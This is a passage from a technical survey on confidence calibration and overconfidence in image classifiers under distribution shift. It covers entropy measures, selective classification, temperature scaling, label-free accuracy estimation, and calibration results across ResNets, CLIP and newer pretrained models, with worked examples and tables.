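Raw entropy values are hard to compare across tasks because the maximum depends on the number of classes, n. It is 2.30 nats for 10 classes and 6.91 for 1,000, so an entropy of 2.2 is close to a uniform guess with 10 classes but only about a third of the maximum with 1,000. Dividing entropy by ln n puts it on a scale from 0 to 1, but this removes only the difference in maximum. Even with the same top probability, normalised entropy can vary with the number of classes. If a classifier gives 0.6 to one class and spreads the rest evenly, its normalised entropy is 0.67 with 10 classes and 0.50 with 1,000.

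Entropy may also be noisier when there are many classes. Weinstein, Fine and Hel-Or (2019), in *Selective Sampling for Accelerating Training of Deep Neural Networks*, tried to speed up training by using only the most uncertain tenth of each large batch. They measured uncertainty by entropy or by a margin, the gap between the two highest scores divided by the distance between those classes' weight vectors. Entropy worked about as well as the margin on CIFAR-10 but failed on CIFAR-100, which they attribute partly to a long tail of uninformative class scores. They also used a different network on each dataset, so the number of classes may not be the only cause.

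### Sharp predictions and wrong predictions

Low entropy means that a prediction is sharp, but detecting overconfidence requires comparing predictions with the true labels. Two networks that give 0.95 to one class on every image and divide the rest in the same way have identical entropies. If one is right on 95% of the images and the other on 70%, only the second is overconfident. A network with high entropy can also be overconfident, for example if its confidence is 0.45 and its accuracy is 0.32.

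The simplest comparison is a histogram of confidence split into right and wrong predictions. For the 1,000 clean and 1,000 shifted images of the earlier example, the counts are:

| Confidence | Clean, right | Clean, wrong | Shifted, right | Shifted, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 558 | 42 | 300 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 210 | 90 | 182 | 168 |
| 0.45 | 45 | 55 | 80 | 170 |
| Total | 813 | 187 | 562 | 438 |

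From clean to shifted images, mean confidence falls from 0.71 to 0.68 for wrong predictions and from 0.87 to 0.81 for right ones. The signed gap still grows because many more predictions are wrong. A paper that reports only the mean confidence of errors could fail to show this growth.

Papers sometimes report the share of errors above a high confidence threshold. In the example, this share barely changes under shift: 22% of the clean errors and 23% of the shifted errors have confidence 0.95. But the error rate among all predictions with confidence 0.95 rises from 7% to 25%. This error rate matters more to someone who acts on confident predictions.

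Separating the entropies of correct and incorrect predictions in the same way shows how much they overlap. It does not give a calibration gap, because an entropy of 0.5 nats does not imply a particular accuracy.

### Risk and coverage

A selective classifier answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold and passes the other images to a person. Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, give the usual definitions. Coverage is the share of images that the classifier answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those images. Moving the threshold traces out a risk-coverage curve, which has three points in the example:

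| Lowest accepted confidence | Clean coverage | Clean risk | Shifted coverage | Shifted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| 0.45 (all images) | 1.00 | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.44 |

Suppose a hospital chooses the 0.95 threshold because 7% is an acceptable error rate. On the shifted images, the classifier passes 60% of cases to doctors instead of 40%, and still gets a quarter of the rest wrong.

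Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare such curves with a perfect ordering, in which the classifier answers every image it gets right before any it gets wrong. If overall accuracy is a, the best possible accuracy at coverage c is 1 when c ≤ a and a/c when c > a. At the 0.95 threshold, the example classifier's accuracy is 7 points below this best possible value on clean images and 25 points below it on shifted ones.

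They bound the shortfall by a sum of five terms:

- label noise, meaning images whose correct label is uncertain even to an ideal classifier;
- the limited capacity of the model;
- ranking error, where confidence puts images in the wrong order;
- sampling noise from a finite test set;
- a remainder for imperfect optimisation and distribution shift.

No ordering could reach the ideal curve on a set with many ambiguous images, so the confidence measure causes only part of the shortfall.

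A risk-coverage curve also gets worse whenever overall accuracy falls, even if the ranking is as good as before. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures the ranking separately from accuracy. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. At 0.5, confidence is useless for finding errors, and at 1 it separates right from wrong predictions perfectly. In the example, AUROC falls from 0.76 on clean images to 0.69 on shifted ones, so the ranking got worse as well as the accuracy. Rabanser and Papernot caution that a higher AUROC does not always mean a better accuracy-coverage curve, so a comparison needs both.

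### Ranking against calibration

Calibration and ranking can change independently. Suppose a two-class network has confidence 0.95 on half its shifted images and 0.75 on the other half, with accuracies of 81% and 63% respectively. Its ECE is 0.13. Temperature scaling with T = 2 lowers the two confidences to 0.81 and 0.63, which match the accuracies, so the ECE drops almost to zero. The AUROC for separating correct predictions from errors stays at 0.61, because the order of the images by confidence is unchanged.

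Temperature scaling never changes the order of predictions ranked by confidence when there are two classes, but it can when there are more, because the new confidence then depends on all the logits rather than on the old confidence alone. The two predictions at the start of this section both have top probability 0.6. At T = 2, the one with a single rival falls to about 0.55, and the one with nine weak rivals falls to 0.29. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) gives an example in which two images swap places, with confidences of 0.576 and 0.512 at T = 1 but 0.411 and 0.428 at T = 3.

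*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* argues that such swaps are very rare, since two images change order only at isolated temperatures. That argument is incomplete, because many pairs could each change order somewhere between 1 and the fitted value. Experiments are better evidence, and their results are mixed. Rabanser and Papernot report that temperature scaling improved calibration but not ranking on vision and language benchmarks. They also cite a 2023 study by Galil and colleagues in which temperature scaling improved selective prediction, and a 2022 study by Zhu and colleagues which argues that calibration can make selective prediction worse. Wu, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-aware Contrastive Learning for Selective Classification*, say only that post-hoc methods "often" leave the ranking unchanged.

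Some decisions require accurate confidence values as well as a good ranking. Fisch and colleagues describe a patient with a 30% chance of developing lung cancer. The prediction "no cancer" will probably be right, but knowing the 30% risk could change the patient's care. They trained a separate network to reject images on which the classifier's confidence is unreliable, whether that confidence is high or low. They trained it on artificially altered images and tested it on other kinds of change. Compared with simple rules such as rejecting the least confident images, the network reduced a squared-error measure of calibration, averaged over coverage levels, by 18 to 25%.

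#### Ranking in vision-language models

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) claim in *Revisiting Confidence Calibration for Misclassification Detection in VLMs* that standard calibration "inherently impairs" the ability to tell right predictions from wrong ones. They studied CLIP, a vision-language model that classifies an image by comparing it with a short text for each class. They prove that if we accept every prediction a calibrated model makes with confidence above a threshold, the share that is right equals the mean confidence of those accepted. If that mean is 0.85, 15% of them are wrong.

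The proof shows only that calibration does not guarantee separation, which is weaker than the claim. If a model's accuracy rises with its confidence, replacing each confidence with the accuracy observed at that level calibrates the model without changing the ranking of its predictions.

Huang and colleagues' own method aims for a step-like reliability curve. At the setting they recommend, predictions with confidence 0.6 should be right about 88% of the time, and those with confidence 0.4 about 12%. The target is deliberately miscalibrated, with underconfidence above 0.5 and overconfidence below it. A small network takes the logits, the image features and the text features of the predicted class as input, and outputs a separate temperature for each image. They trained it on 16 labelled images per class.

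The table gives AUROC for plain CLIP, CLIP with feature clipping (a recent post-hoc calibration method) and CLIP with per-image temperatures. The last column gives the gain over plain CLIP in a separate test on classes absent from the calibration images.

| Images | CLIP | Feature clipping | Per-image temperatures | Gain on absent classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures (DTD) | 0.762 | 0.749 | 0.802 | 0.010 |
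| Flowers (Flowers102) | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.886 | 0.005 |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 0.650 | 0.685 | 0.788 | 0.006 |
| Aerial scenes (RESISC45) | 0.779 | 0.781 | 0.808 | 0.002 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.813 | 0.816 | 0.915 | 0.005 |
| Birds (CUB) | 0.807 | 0.805 | 0.812 | 0.001 |

Feature clipping raises the average from 0.779 to 0.785, and per-image temperatures raise it to 0.835. On average over the six datasets, a user who wants to catch 90% of CLIP's errors must also flag 54% of its correct predictions. Per-image temperatures reduce that to 40%.

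Most of this advantage depends on having labelled examples of each class. For classes without them, the gain is at most one point, even on the satellite images and digits, where it had been 14 and 10 points. The gains under distribution shift are also modest. After training on ordinary ImageNet validation photographs, the method raised AUROC from 0.657 to 0.682 on ImageNet-A and from 0.805 to 0.813 on ImageNet-Sketch.

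The Brier score also improved slightly on both, from 0.814 to 0.796 and from 0.732 to 0.721. Huang and colleagues treat this as evidence of competitive calibration, but better ranking alone can lower a Brier score, and they do not report ECE on these images.

A calibration method can also fail on individual images. *Optimizing Calibration by Gaining Aware of Prediction Correctness* (2024) shows a photograph of a cat to which a classifier gives 0.412 for the right class and 0.455 for a wrong one. A post-hoc calibrator trained with cross-entropy raises the wrong class to 0.538. Sharpening the output takes probability from the minor classes, which can raise both the true class and the leading wrong class. The paper's alternative loss trains the calibrator to give high confidence to every right prediction and low confidence to every wrong one, and it lowers the wrong class to 0.292. Separating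 right predictions from wrong ones in this way goes beyond calibration, which concerns only averages over many images.

### Entropy skewness during training

Entropy needs no labels, so researchers can track it throughout training, and some losses include it as a penalty. Nunez, Merth and colleagues (2023), in *On the Efficacy of Multi-scale Data Samplers for Vision Applications*, used it to compare training at one image resolution with training at several. After each epoch (one pass through the training data) they computed the entropy Hⱼ of every validation image and then the skewness of those N values:

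Skewness = (1/N) Σⱼ ((Hⱼ − μ) / σ)³

where μ is the mean entropy and σ the standard deviation. Early in training most images have high entropy and a few have low entropy, so the distribution has a tail on the left and its skewness is negative. Later most images have low entropy, the tail is on the right and the skewness is positive. Nunez and colleagues read the speed of this change as the rate at which a network becomes more certain.

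Skewness describes the shape of the entropy distribution but not its level. If nine of ten images have an entropy of 0.1 nats and the tenth has 2.0, the skewness is 2.67. It is also 2.67 if nine have 1.9 nats and the tenth has 2.2, although a ten-class network with those entropies is close to guessing on every image. A change from negative to positive skewness therefore shows that most images now lie at the lower end of the network's own entropy range. The mean or median entropy shows how certain the network has become.

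The move also doesn't show overconfidence, because the formula doesn't use labels. A network that learns to classify well could produce the same curve as one whose predictions become sharper without becoming more accurate. Nunez and colleagues computed the curve on ordinary ImageNet validation images, so it doesn't measure confidence under distribution shift either.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

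If a network were calibrated on shifted images, its mean confidence there would equal its accuracy, and nobody would need to label them. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, compare this estimate with several refinements. Difference of confidence starts from the known accuracy on clean images and subtracts the drop in mean confidence:

estimated accuracy = clean accuracy − (clean mean confidence − shifted mean confidence)

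Average thresholded confidence sets a threshold so that the share of clean images with confidence above it equals the accuracy on clean images. It then estimates accuracy on the shifted set as the share of shifted images with confidence above the same threshold.

In the running example, the true accuracy on the shifted data is 0.562. Mean confidence gives an estimate of 0.755, and difference of confidence gives 0.813 − (0.840 − 0.755) = 0.728. For the threshold method, the threshold falls among the images with confidence 0.75. Breaking those ties at random gives an estimate of about 0.65, which is closer but still about nine percentage points too high.

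The size of these errors follows from the network's calibration. Mean confidence is off by the signed gap on the shifted images, here 0.193. Difference of confidence is off by the change in the signed gap, 0.166, so it corrects for overconfidence already present on clean images but not for overconfidence that the shift adds. The threshold method can be accurate even when the network is miscalibrated, as long as the share of images above the threshold still matches the accuracy. All three methods give the same estimate for two shifted sets with the same confidences, even if their accuracies differ.

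Deng and colleagues describe a common failure in which a network is confident on every image but assigns most of them to a few classes. They therefore also measure how widely the predictions spread over the classes. Their preferred score is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values of the table of predicted probabilities, scaled to have a maximum of 1. With ten classes, the score is 1 if the network is certain of every prediction and uses all classes equally. It drops to 0.32 if the network is just as certain but always predicts the same class, while mean confidence would still give an accuracy estimate of 100%.

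Thresholded confidence and difference of confidence tracked accuracy well on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-C. They did worse for some architectures on CUB-200, a set of bird photographs, and on ImageNet-3D, whose shifts are three-dimensional changes. Scores that combine confidence with spread, such as the nuclear norm, generally did best. Deng and colleagues judged each score by how closely it correlated with true accuracy across many test sets. An estimate that is always 15 points too high would still correlate perfectly with true accuracy, so a strong correlation does not show that the estimate is right.

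Spread over classes is also a poor guide when some classes are much more common than others. If 95% of the scans in a screening programme are healthy, a good classifier should give nearly all of them the same label. Deng and colleagues found their combined scores resilient to moderate imbalance but acknowledge limits when it is severe. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) addresses imbalance by calibrating confidence separately for each class before estimating accuracy, which also allows it to estimate measures such as the F1 score.

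Labelling a small sample allows a direct check of estimated accuracy. In the running example, labelling 200 randomly chosen shifted images would give the accuracy to within about seven percentage points at 95% confidence, which is enough to detect the 17-point error in the difference-of-confidence estimate.

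## Why confidence falls less than accuracy on shifted images

A prediction is correct when the true class has the largest logit. Its confidence depends on how far the largest logit exceeds the others, regardless of which class that logit belongs to. A shift that gives a wrong class the largest logit therefore lowers accuracy, but it lowers confidence only if it also narrows the gap between the largest logit and the others.

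### Training keeps enlarging the logits

Cross-entropy never reaches zero for finite logits, so a network that already classifies a training image correctly can still lower its loss by enlarging the differences between its logits. The table starts from the logits (4, 2, 0), with the first class correct, and doubles them twice. The last column gives the confidence on a blurred copy of the image, assuming that blurring halves the differences between the logits.

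| Logits | Confidence | Loss | Confidence on the blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2, 0) | 0.867 | 0.143 | 0.665 |
| (8, 4, 0) | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.867 |
| (16, 8, 0) | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0.982 |

Each doubling of the logits lowers the loss without changing the predicted class. It also makes confidence less sensitive to the blur, so the blur reduces confidence by 20 percentage points in the first row and only 2 in the last. If the blur also causes errors, the network with the largest logits makes them with the highest confidence.

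Guo and colleagues proposed that enlarged logits cause overconfidence on clean images, but this cannot fully explain overconfidence under shift. Temperature scaling exactly reverses a uniform enlargement of the logits, so if that were the only problem, a temperature fitted on clean images would also restore calibration on shifted ones. In the experiments described below, it helps but usually leaves a large calibration error.

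### Features that no longer predict the class

A network learns any feature that helps it predict the labels of its training images, including those linked to the label only by accident. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of marks that technicians put on chest X-rays. Hospitals may differ in how they use these marks, even though cancer looks the same on an X-ray at every hospital.

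Suppose the visible signs in a scan support a probability of 0.73 that the patient is ill (log-odds of 1). In the training hospital, technicians mark mostly the scans of sick patients, and the mark adds 2 to the log-odds. The network correctly reports 0.95 for the marked scan. In a second hospital, technicians mark scans at random, so the right probability for the same scan is 0.73. The network still reports 0.95 because the mark looks the same.

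Here the relation between image and label has changed, so this is not covariate shift, but covariate shift can cause a similar failure. If every dog in the training set had floppy ears and every cat had upright ones, a network could do well by ear shape alone, and it would then confidently label a husky as a cat. The correct label for a picture of a husky is "dog" both before and after the shift, but relying on ear shape caused no errors on the training images.

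Tian and colleagues offer a reason why some shifts lower confidence more than others. The last layer computes each logit from the image's feature vector f and the class's weight vector wₖ:

zₖ = ‖f‖ · ‖wₖ‖ · cos φₖ

where φₖ is the angle between the two vectors. The difference between the largest logit and the average logit is therefore the length of the feature vector multiplied by a term that depends on the angles and the class weights. This difference also determines, to within ln n for n classes, how far the predicted probabilities are from uniform, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

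Tian and colleagues' intuition is that noise weakens the network's activations, which shortens the feature vector and lowers confidence even if the angles stay the same. A sharp photograph of an unfamiliar dog breed may activate the learned features as strongly as one of a familiar breed, in which case confidence would fall less. They did not study that case, but the experiments on unseen subtypes below fit the idea.

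### ReLU networks far from the training data

Many convolutional networks use the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions and is linear within each one. In region r, its logits are f(x) = Vʳx + aʳ, where the matrix Vʳ has one row per class.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove what happens when an input x is multiplied by an ever larger number α. If no region's matrix has two identical rows, then for almost every x there is a class k such that

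softmaxₖ( f(αx) ) → 1 as α → ∞

The proof follows the straight line from the origin through x. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, the line eventually enters one region and stays there. Within that region, each logit changes at a constant rate set by its row of the matrix, so the gap between the logit with the highest rate and the others grows without limit. If three logits start at zero and grow at rates of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, confidence is 0.67 at α = 10 and 0.993 at α = 50.

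The theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual layers with ReLU or leaky ReLU activations, as well as average and max pooling. Hein and colleagues consider the condition on the rows very weak for a normally trained network. The theorem does not cover vision transformers because their attention layers are not piecewise linear. A fixed temperature T cannot prevent the effect because dividing the logits by T only slows their growth. Some other classifiers avoid the problem, such as radial basis function networks, which compute their logits from the distances to training examples and approach a uniform prediction far from those examples.

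The result has little bearing on a slightly blurred or noisy photograph. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, which limits how far an image can be scaled, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem therefore does not directly apply to images. Mild corruption also moves an image only a short distance, and usually not straight out from the origin. The theorem gives the limit of confidence along that line, but confidence may fall first.

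Hein and colleagues' own measurements suggest that confidence often does fall on unfamiliar images whose pixel values are within the valid range. A network trained on CIFAR-10 had a mean confidence of 0.95 on its own test images, 0.83 on smoothed noise and 0.80 on photographs of house numbers. The last two values are still far too high for images that show none of the ten classes. To reach 99.9% confidence on random noise, the researchers had to multiply the pixel values by a median factor of 8.1, which takes most pixels out of the valid range. After they forced the scaled images back into that range, 99.9% of them still received more than 95% confidence. Valid images that receive unjustified confidence are therefore easy to construct, but these images don't resemble anything a camera would produce.

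### Calibration holds for one mixture of images

A change in the mix of images can by itself make a calibrated classifier miscalibrated, as the earlier example of easy and hard images showed. Salvador and colleagues define an image's calibrated confidence relative to a distribution, as the share of correct predictions among all images from that distribution that receive the same output. This share can change when the distribution changes.

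A hypothetical network classifies images as cats or dogs, always with a confidence of 0.9 or 0.6. Of its 1,000 source images, 800 show animals in daylight and 200 show them at dusk.

| Confidence | Daylight images | Correct | Dusk images | Correct | Accuracy of both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 600 | 570 (95%) | 100 | 60 (60%) | 630 of 700 = 0.90 |
| 0.6 | 200 | 130 (65%) | 100 | 50 (50%) | 180 of 300 = 0.60 |

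Accuracy equals confidence at both levels, so the ECE is zero. Temperature scaling would leave the network unchanged, since T = 1 gives the lowest cross-entropy. But the network is underconfident by 5 points in daylight and overconfident by 20 points at dusk, and the errors cancel because daylight images are four times as common as dusk images.

Now suppose the network runs in winter, when 400 of every 1,000 images show daylight and 600 show dusk. Nothing changes within either group.

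| Confidence | Daylight images | Correct | Dusk images | Correct | Accuracy of both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 300 | 285 (95%) | 300 | 180 (60%) | 465 of 600 = 0.775 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 65 (65%) | 300 | 150 (50%) | 215 of 400 = 0.5375 |

Mean confidence falls from 0.81 to 0.78, while accuracy falls from 0.81 to 0.68. The signed gap is now 0.10, which is also the weighted average of the two groups' gaps, 0.4 × (−0.05) + 0.6 × 0.20. A shift toward more daylight images would instead have made the network underconfident, by 5 points if all the images were daylight.

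The network loses calibration because the gap between confidence and accuracy differs between the groups. If it had been calibrated on daylight and dusk images separately, it would have stayed calibrated on any mixture of the two, as Wald and colleagues note. They suggest treating differences in calibration between groups as a warning sign. If patients with a predicted probability of 0.9 are ill 85% of the time in one hospital and 95% of the time in another, the classifier may be relying on a feature whose link to the disease is unstable.

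Wald and colleagues consider a simple case, a linear classifier with normally distributed features, d of which have an unstable link to the label. They prove that if the classifier is calibrated in each of more than 2d sufficiently varied environments, it must give those d features zero weight and will also be calibrated in new environments. Deep networks do not meet these assumptions, and few image collections come from so many distinct environments.

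### Calibration error on corrupted photographs

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) describe *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* as the first large comparison of confidence estimates under shift. They trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet, then tested both on images with 16 types of corruption, each at five severities. As severity rose, accuracy fell and calibration error grew on both datasets.

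The summary tables pool all five corruption severities and give quartiles of the ECE over the corrupted sets.

| Training images | Temperature scaling | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | no | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| CIFAR-10 | yes | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| ImageNet | no | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| ImageNet | yes | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |

Ovadia and colleagues fitted the temperature on clean images. Scaling with it lowers the median ECE by 61% on CIFAR-10 and 29% on ImageNet, but the upper quartile by only 38% and 21%, so it removes a smaller share of the error on the sets where the error is largest. One would expect this if enlarged logits explain part of the error and the changed relation between confidence and correctness explains the rest.

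Doubling the number of filters in the CIFAR-10 network improved neither its accuracy nor its calibration at medium and high severities of shift. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks did help.

The ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, but Salvador and colleagues interpret these results as growing overconfidence. The results are now mainly of historical interest because they describe two ResNets trained from scratch, and some newer models start out underconfident on clean photographs. Their more lasting lesson is about method, since a low calibration error on clean images did not usually predict a low one on corrupted images.

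### Unseen breeds, ages and species

A photograph of an unseen subtype shows no visible damage, unlike a corrupted photograph. In *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples*, Li and Hoiem (2018) trained an 18-layer ResNet to tell cats from dogs using 20 dog breeds and 9 cat breeds, then tested it on 5 other dog breeds and 3 other cat breeds. They also trained a classifier to tell men's faces from women's on ages 18 to 59 and tested it on other ages. A third classifier, for broad animal groups, was trained on half of the subclasses in each group and tested on the other half.

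The last two columns give the error rate among predictions with at least 99% confidence, which would be at most 1% for a calibrated network.

| Task | Error, familiar | Error, novel | ECE, familiar | ECE, novel | Error at 99% confidence, familiar | Error at 99% confidence, novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 1.6% | 9.5% | 0.010 | 0.078 | 0.4% | 5.3% |
| Man or woman | 2.8% | 14.7% | 0.013 | 0.109 | 0.5% | 6.0% |
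| Animal group | 10.4% | 29.1% | 0.048 | 0.187 | 1.3% | 8.7% |

The cat-and-dog network lost 8 points of accuracy on the new breeds. If its calibration error was all overconfidence, its mean confidence fell by only about one point. Li and Hoiem attribute such results to the training loss, which constrains a network's output only for images similar to its training images. For other images, the output can take almost any value, including a confident wrong one.

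A fourth experiment shows that new images alone need not cause a large calibration error. Li and Hoiem trained a network to detect 20 kinds of object in one collection of Flickr photographs and tested it on another collection, which different people had assembled with similar methods. The ECE rose only from 0.005 to 0.010.

Temperature scaling, fitted on familiar images, lowered the error rate at 99% confidence from 5.3% to 2.2% on the new breeds. The fitted temperatures were still too low for the novel images in all three tasks in the table.

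#### Corruption and new subtypes at equal accuracy loss

These experiments leave open whether unseen subtypes are worse for calibration than corruption, since a shift that lowers accuracy more will tend to lower confidence more too. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu, 2026) therefore compares the two at the same loss of accuracy. Its networks predict broad categories, such as "dog" or "fungus", and are trained on only some subtypes of each category. The largest test uses 25 ImageNet categories, with 383 subtypes in training and 3,872 held out. The others use two collections from BREEDS (a benchmark that splits ImageNet classes into seen and unseen subtypes), 25 biological orders from the wildlife collection iNaturalist, and the 20 broad categories of CIFAR-100.

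Su and colleagues trained AlexNet, ResNet-18, ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer) and ConvNeXt-T (a recent convolutional network) from scratch. They used only AlexNet and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. In all 22 combinations of network and dataset, accuracy fell more than confidence on unseen subtypes, and the expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 5 to 28 points.

To compare unseen subtypes with corruption, they applied the 15 standard ImageNet-C corruptions to the test images of seen subtypes. They then interpolated between severities to find the severity at which each corruption reduced accuracy as much as the unseen subtypes did. The table gives the results for ResNet-50 in per cent, with the loss of confidence in percentage points.

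| Images | Accuracy, seen | Accuracy, unseen | Confidence, seen | Confidence, unseen | Confidence lost to matched corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 25 categories | 91.0 | 60.7 | 93.4 | 82.3 | 18.6 |
| BREEDS, living things | 89.2 | 56.8 | 93.4 | 84.4 | 19.0 |
| BREEDS, objects | 84.0 | 45.3 | 88.1 | 71.8 | 23.1 |
| iNaturalist, 25 orders | 76.2 | 63.6 | 86.6 | 82.9 | 8.3 |

Corruption and unseen subtypes each lowered accuracy by about 28 points on average, but confidence fell by only 17.3 points under corruption and 9.9 under unseen subtypes. The iNaturalist figure is the least certain because it is based on only three corruptions. The others lowered accuracy too much to include, even at the lowest severity.

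The network's internal features help explain the difference. Su and colleagues measured how far each image's features lay from the centre of the nearest seen class, and found that images of unseen subtypes were slightly closer than images of seen ones. Su and colleagues suggest that a network trained only on broad labels maps all subtypes of a category, including new ones, to similar features.

Confidence also became less useful for finding errors. On the 25 ImageNet categories, the AUROC for separating right predictions from wrong ones dropped from 0.93 to 0.78. A temperature fitted on seen subtypes reduced the ECE on unseen ones only from 21.7 to 17.8 points. Fitting it on the unseen subtypes reduced their ECE to between 2 and 5 points across the datasets but raised the ECE on seen subtypes to about 10, so, as in the daylight and dusk example, no single correction suits both groups.

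#### Which categories fail

The averages don't show how widely accuracy and calibration varied between categories. The training set had 117 subtypes of dog, and accuracy on unseen dogs was 96.0%, with an ECE of 2.2 points. It had only three subtypes of big cat, and accuracy on unseen big cats was 5.3%, with an ECE of 80.6 points, which implies a mean confidence of roughly 86%. Many of these images may have been classified as "cat", which was a separate category.

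Categories with more subtypes in ImageNet also have more training images, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. Su and colleagues therefore ran another experiment with a fixed number of images per category. Increasing the number of subtypes from one to four raised accuracy on unseen subtypes from 26% to 46%, and reduced the difference in ECE between unseen and seen subtypes from 30.6 to 22.6 points. More varied training images therefore help even when their number stays the same, though a large error remained.

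Most of these results come from networks trained from scratch, in single training runs with one repeat as a check. When Su and colleagues used a ResNet-50 pretrained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the difference between unseen subtypes and corruption nearly disappeared. For each point of accuracy lost, confidence fell by 0.52 points on unseen subtypes and 0.56 on corrupted images. Without pretraining, it fell by 0.37 and 0.76, although the second figure is nearer 0.6 in the table's matched comparison. Pretraining reduced the difference in ECE between unseen and seen subtypes from 19.2 to 12.8 points, but the network was still clearly overconfident on the unseen subtypes.

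## How model generation and pretraining change the error

Most of the networks in the experiments above were ResNets or similar designs that learned only from ImageNet or CIFAR. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), tested whether newer models with far more pretraining were as badly calibrated. They measured 180 models from 16 families on 79 test sets. Their main comparison covers seven families:

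- ViT, the vision transformers, and MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolution nor attention, both with pretraining on large labelled collections;
- BiT, a ResNet design with the same kind of pretraining;
- ResNeXt-WSL, a convolutional network that first learned to predict the hashtags of social media images;
- SimCLR, a ResNet that first learned from images without labels;
- AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the ImageNet challenge in 2012;
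- CLIP, used "zero-shot", which means that it matched images to the ImageNet class names without any training on ImageNet labels.

All the families except CLIP had their final training on ImageNet. Minderer and colleagues set aside 20% of the ImageNet validation images for temperature scaling and computed ECE on the rest, using 100 equal-mass bins.

### Accuracy and calibration in 2021

On clean images, ViT, MLP-Mixer and BiT were more accurate and better calibrated than AlexNet and the networks that Guo and colleagues tested in 2017. The newest designs, ViT and MLP-Mixer, remained better calibrated after temperature scaling, so their advantage did not come only from a better average level of confidence. Zero-shot CLIP was well calibrated for its accuracy.

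Minderer and colleagues found that calibration error generally grew with the severity of corruption on ImageNet-C, but more slowly for ViT and MLP-Mixer than for the other families of network. The order of the families also stayed much the same on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. Ovadia and colleagues had found that good calibration on clean images did not usually predict good calibration on corrupted ones. The two results are compatible because Ovadia and colleagues compared training and correction methods on a few networks, whereas Minderer and colleagues compared different families.

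Within most model families, larger models had a slightly higher ECE than smaller ones on clean images, as Guo and colleagues had reported. But on severely corrupted images, the larger models usually had the lower ECE, most clearly after temperature scaling.

Small differences in ECE can matter less than differences in accuracy. Minderer and colleagues compared a large BiT model with a small one whose error rate was 8 percentage points higher but whose ECE was 0.009 lower. They assumed that a user sends low-confidence images to a person for review at a fixed cost per image. The large model was cheaper at every ratio of error cost to review cost they tried, as long as the user sent no more than 70% of the images for review.

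They also found that such comparisons can depend on the number of bins used to compute ECE. Among the BiT models, the relation between ECE and accuracy reversed when the number of bins rose from 15 to 5,000. With 5,000 bins, each bin held only eight images, and chance errors inflated the ECE of the less accurate models most.

### Underconfidence on clean photographs

The 2021 conclusion was that better models would also tend to be better calibrated. Hekler and colleagues tested this in 2025 on three established and three newer models. In the table, ImageNet-1k is the usual set of 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-21k and ImageNet-22k are two names for the much larger collection it comes from.

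| Model | Group | Design | Training before ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | established | convolutional | none |
| Swin-S3-B | established | transformer | none |
| ViT-B/16 | established | transformer | ImageNet-21k |
| ConvNeXt-B | newer | convolutional | ImageNet-22k |
| BEiT-B/16 | newer | transformer | ImageNet-22k, first by masked image modelling, then with labels |
| EVA-S/14 | newer | transformer | ImageNet-22k, by masked image modelling |

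Masked image modelling hides parts of an image and trains the network to fill them in, so it needs no labels. All six models then had a final round of training on ImageNet-1k.

Hekler and colleagues report ECE with 15 equal-mass bins, although their methods section describes equally spaced ones. They found the same patterns with 25 and 50 bins. They fitted each correction on 10% of the clean validation images and left the corrupted copies of those images out of the tests.

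On clean images, the newer models were more accurate but had higher calibration errors. ConvNeXt had 86.2% accuracy and an ECE of 0.094, while ViT had 81.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.038. Reliability diagrams showed that the newer models were underconfident, whereas the established models tended to be overconfident. If ConvNeXt was underconfident in every bin, its mean confidence was about 0.77.

Temperature scaling reduced ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt but only to 0.021 for ViT. After this correction, ConvNeXt, the newer model, was both more accurate and better calibrated, as in the 2021 comparison. The break with the earlier trend therefore comes mainly from the average level of confidence, which a single temperature can correct on clean images. Temperature scaling hardly changed Swin's calibration. Isotonic regression and splines, which are more flexible, did better than temperature scaling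 on clean images for all six models.

As corruption became more severe across the 95 ImageNet-C sets, ECE rose for the established models but fell for the newer ones, even though their error rate increased. On ImageNetV2, ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer models and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the established ones. On ImageNet-A, it stayed roughly stable for the newer models and rose sharply for the established ones, though ResNet-50's result partly reflects how the images were selected.

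### How a shift cancels underconfidence

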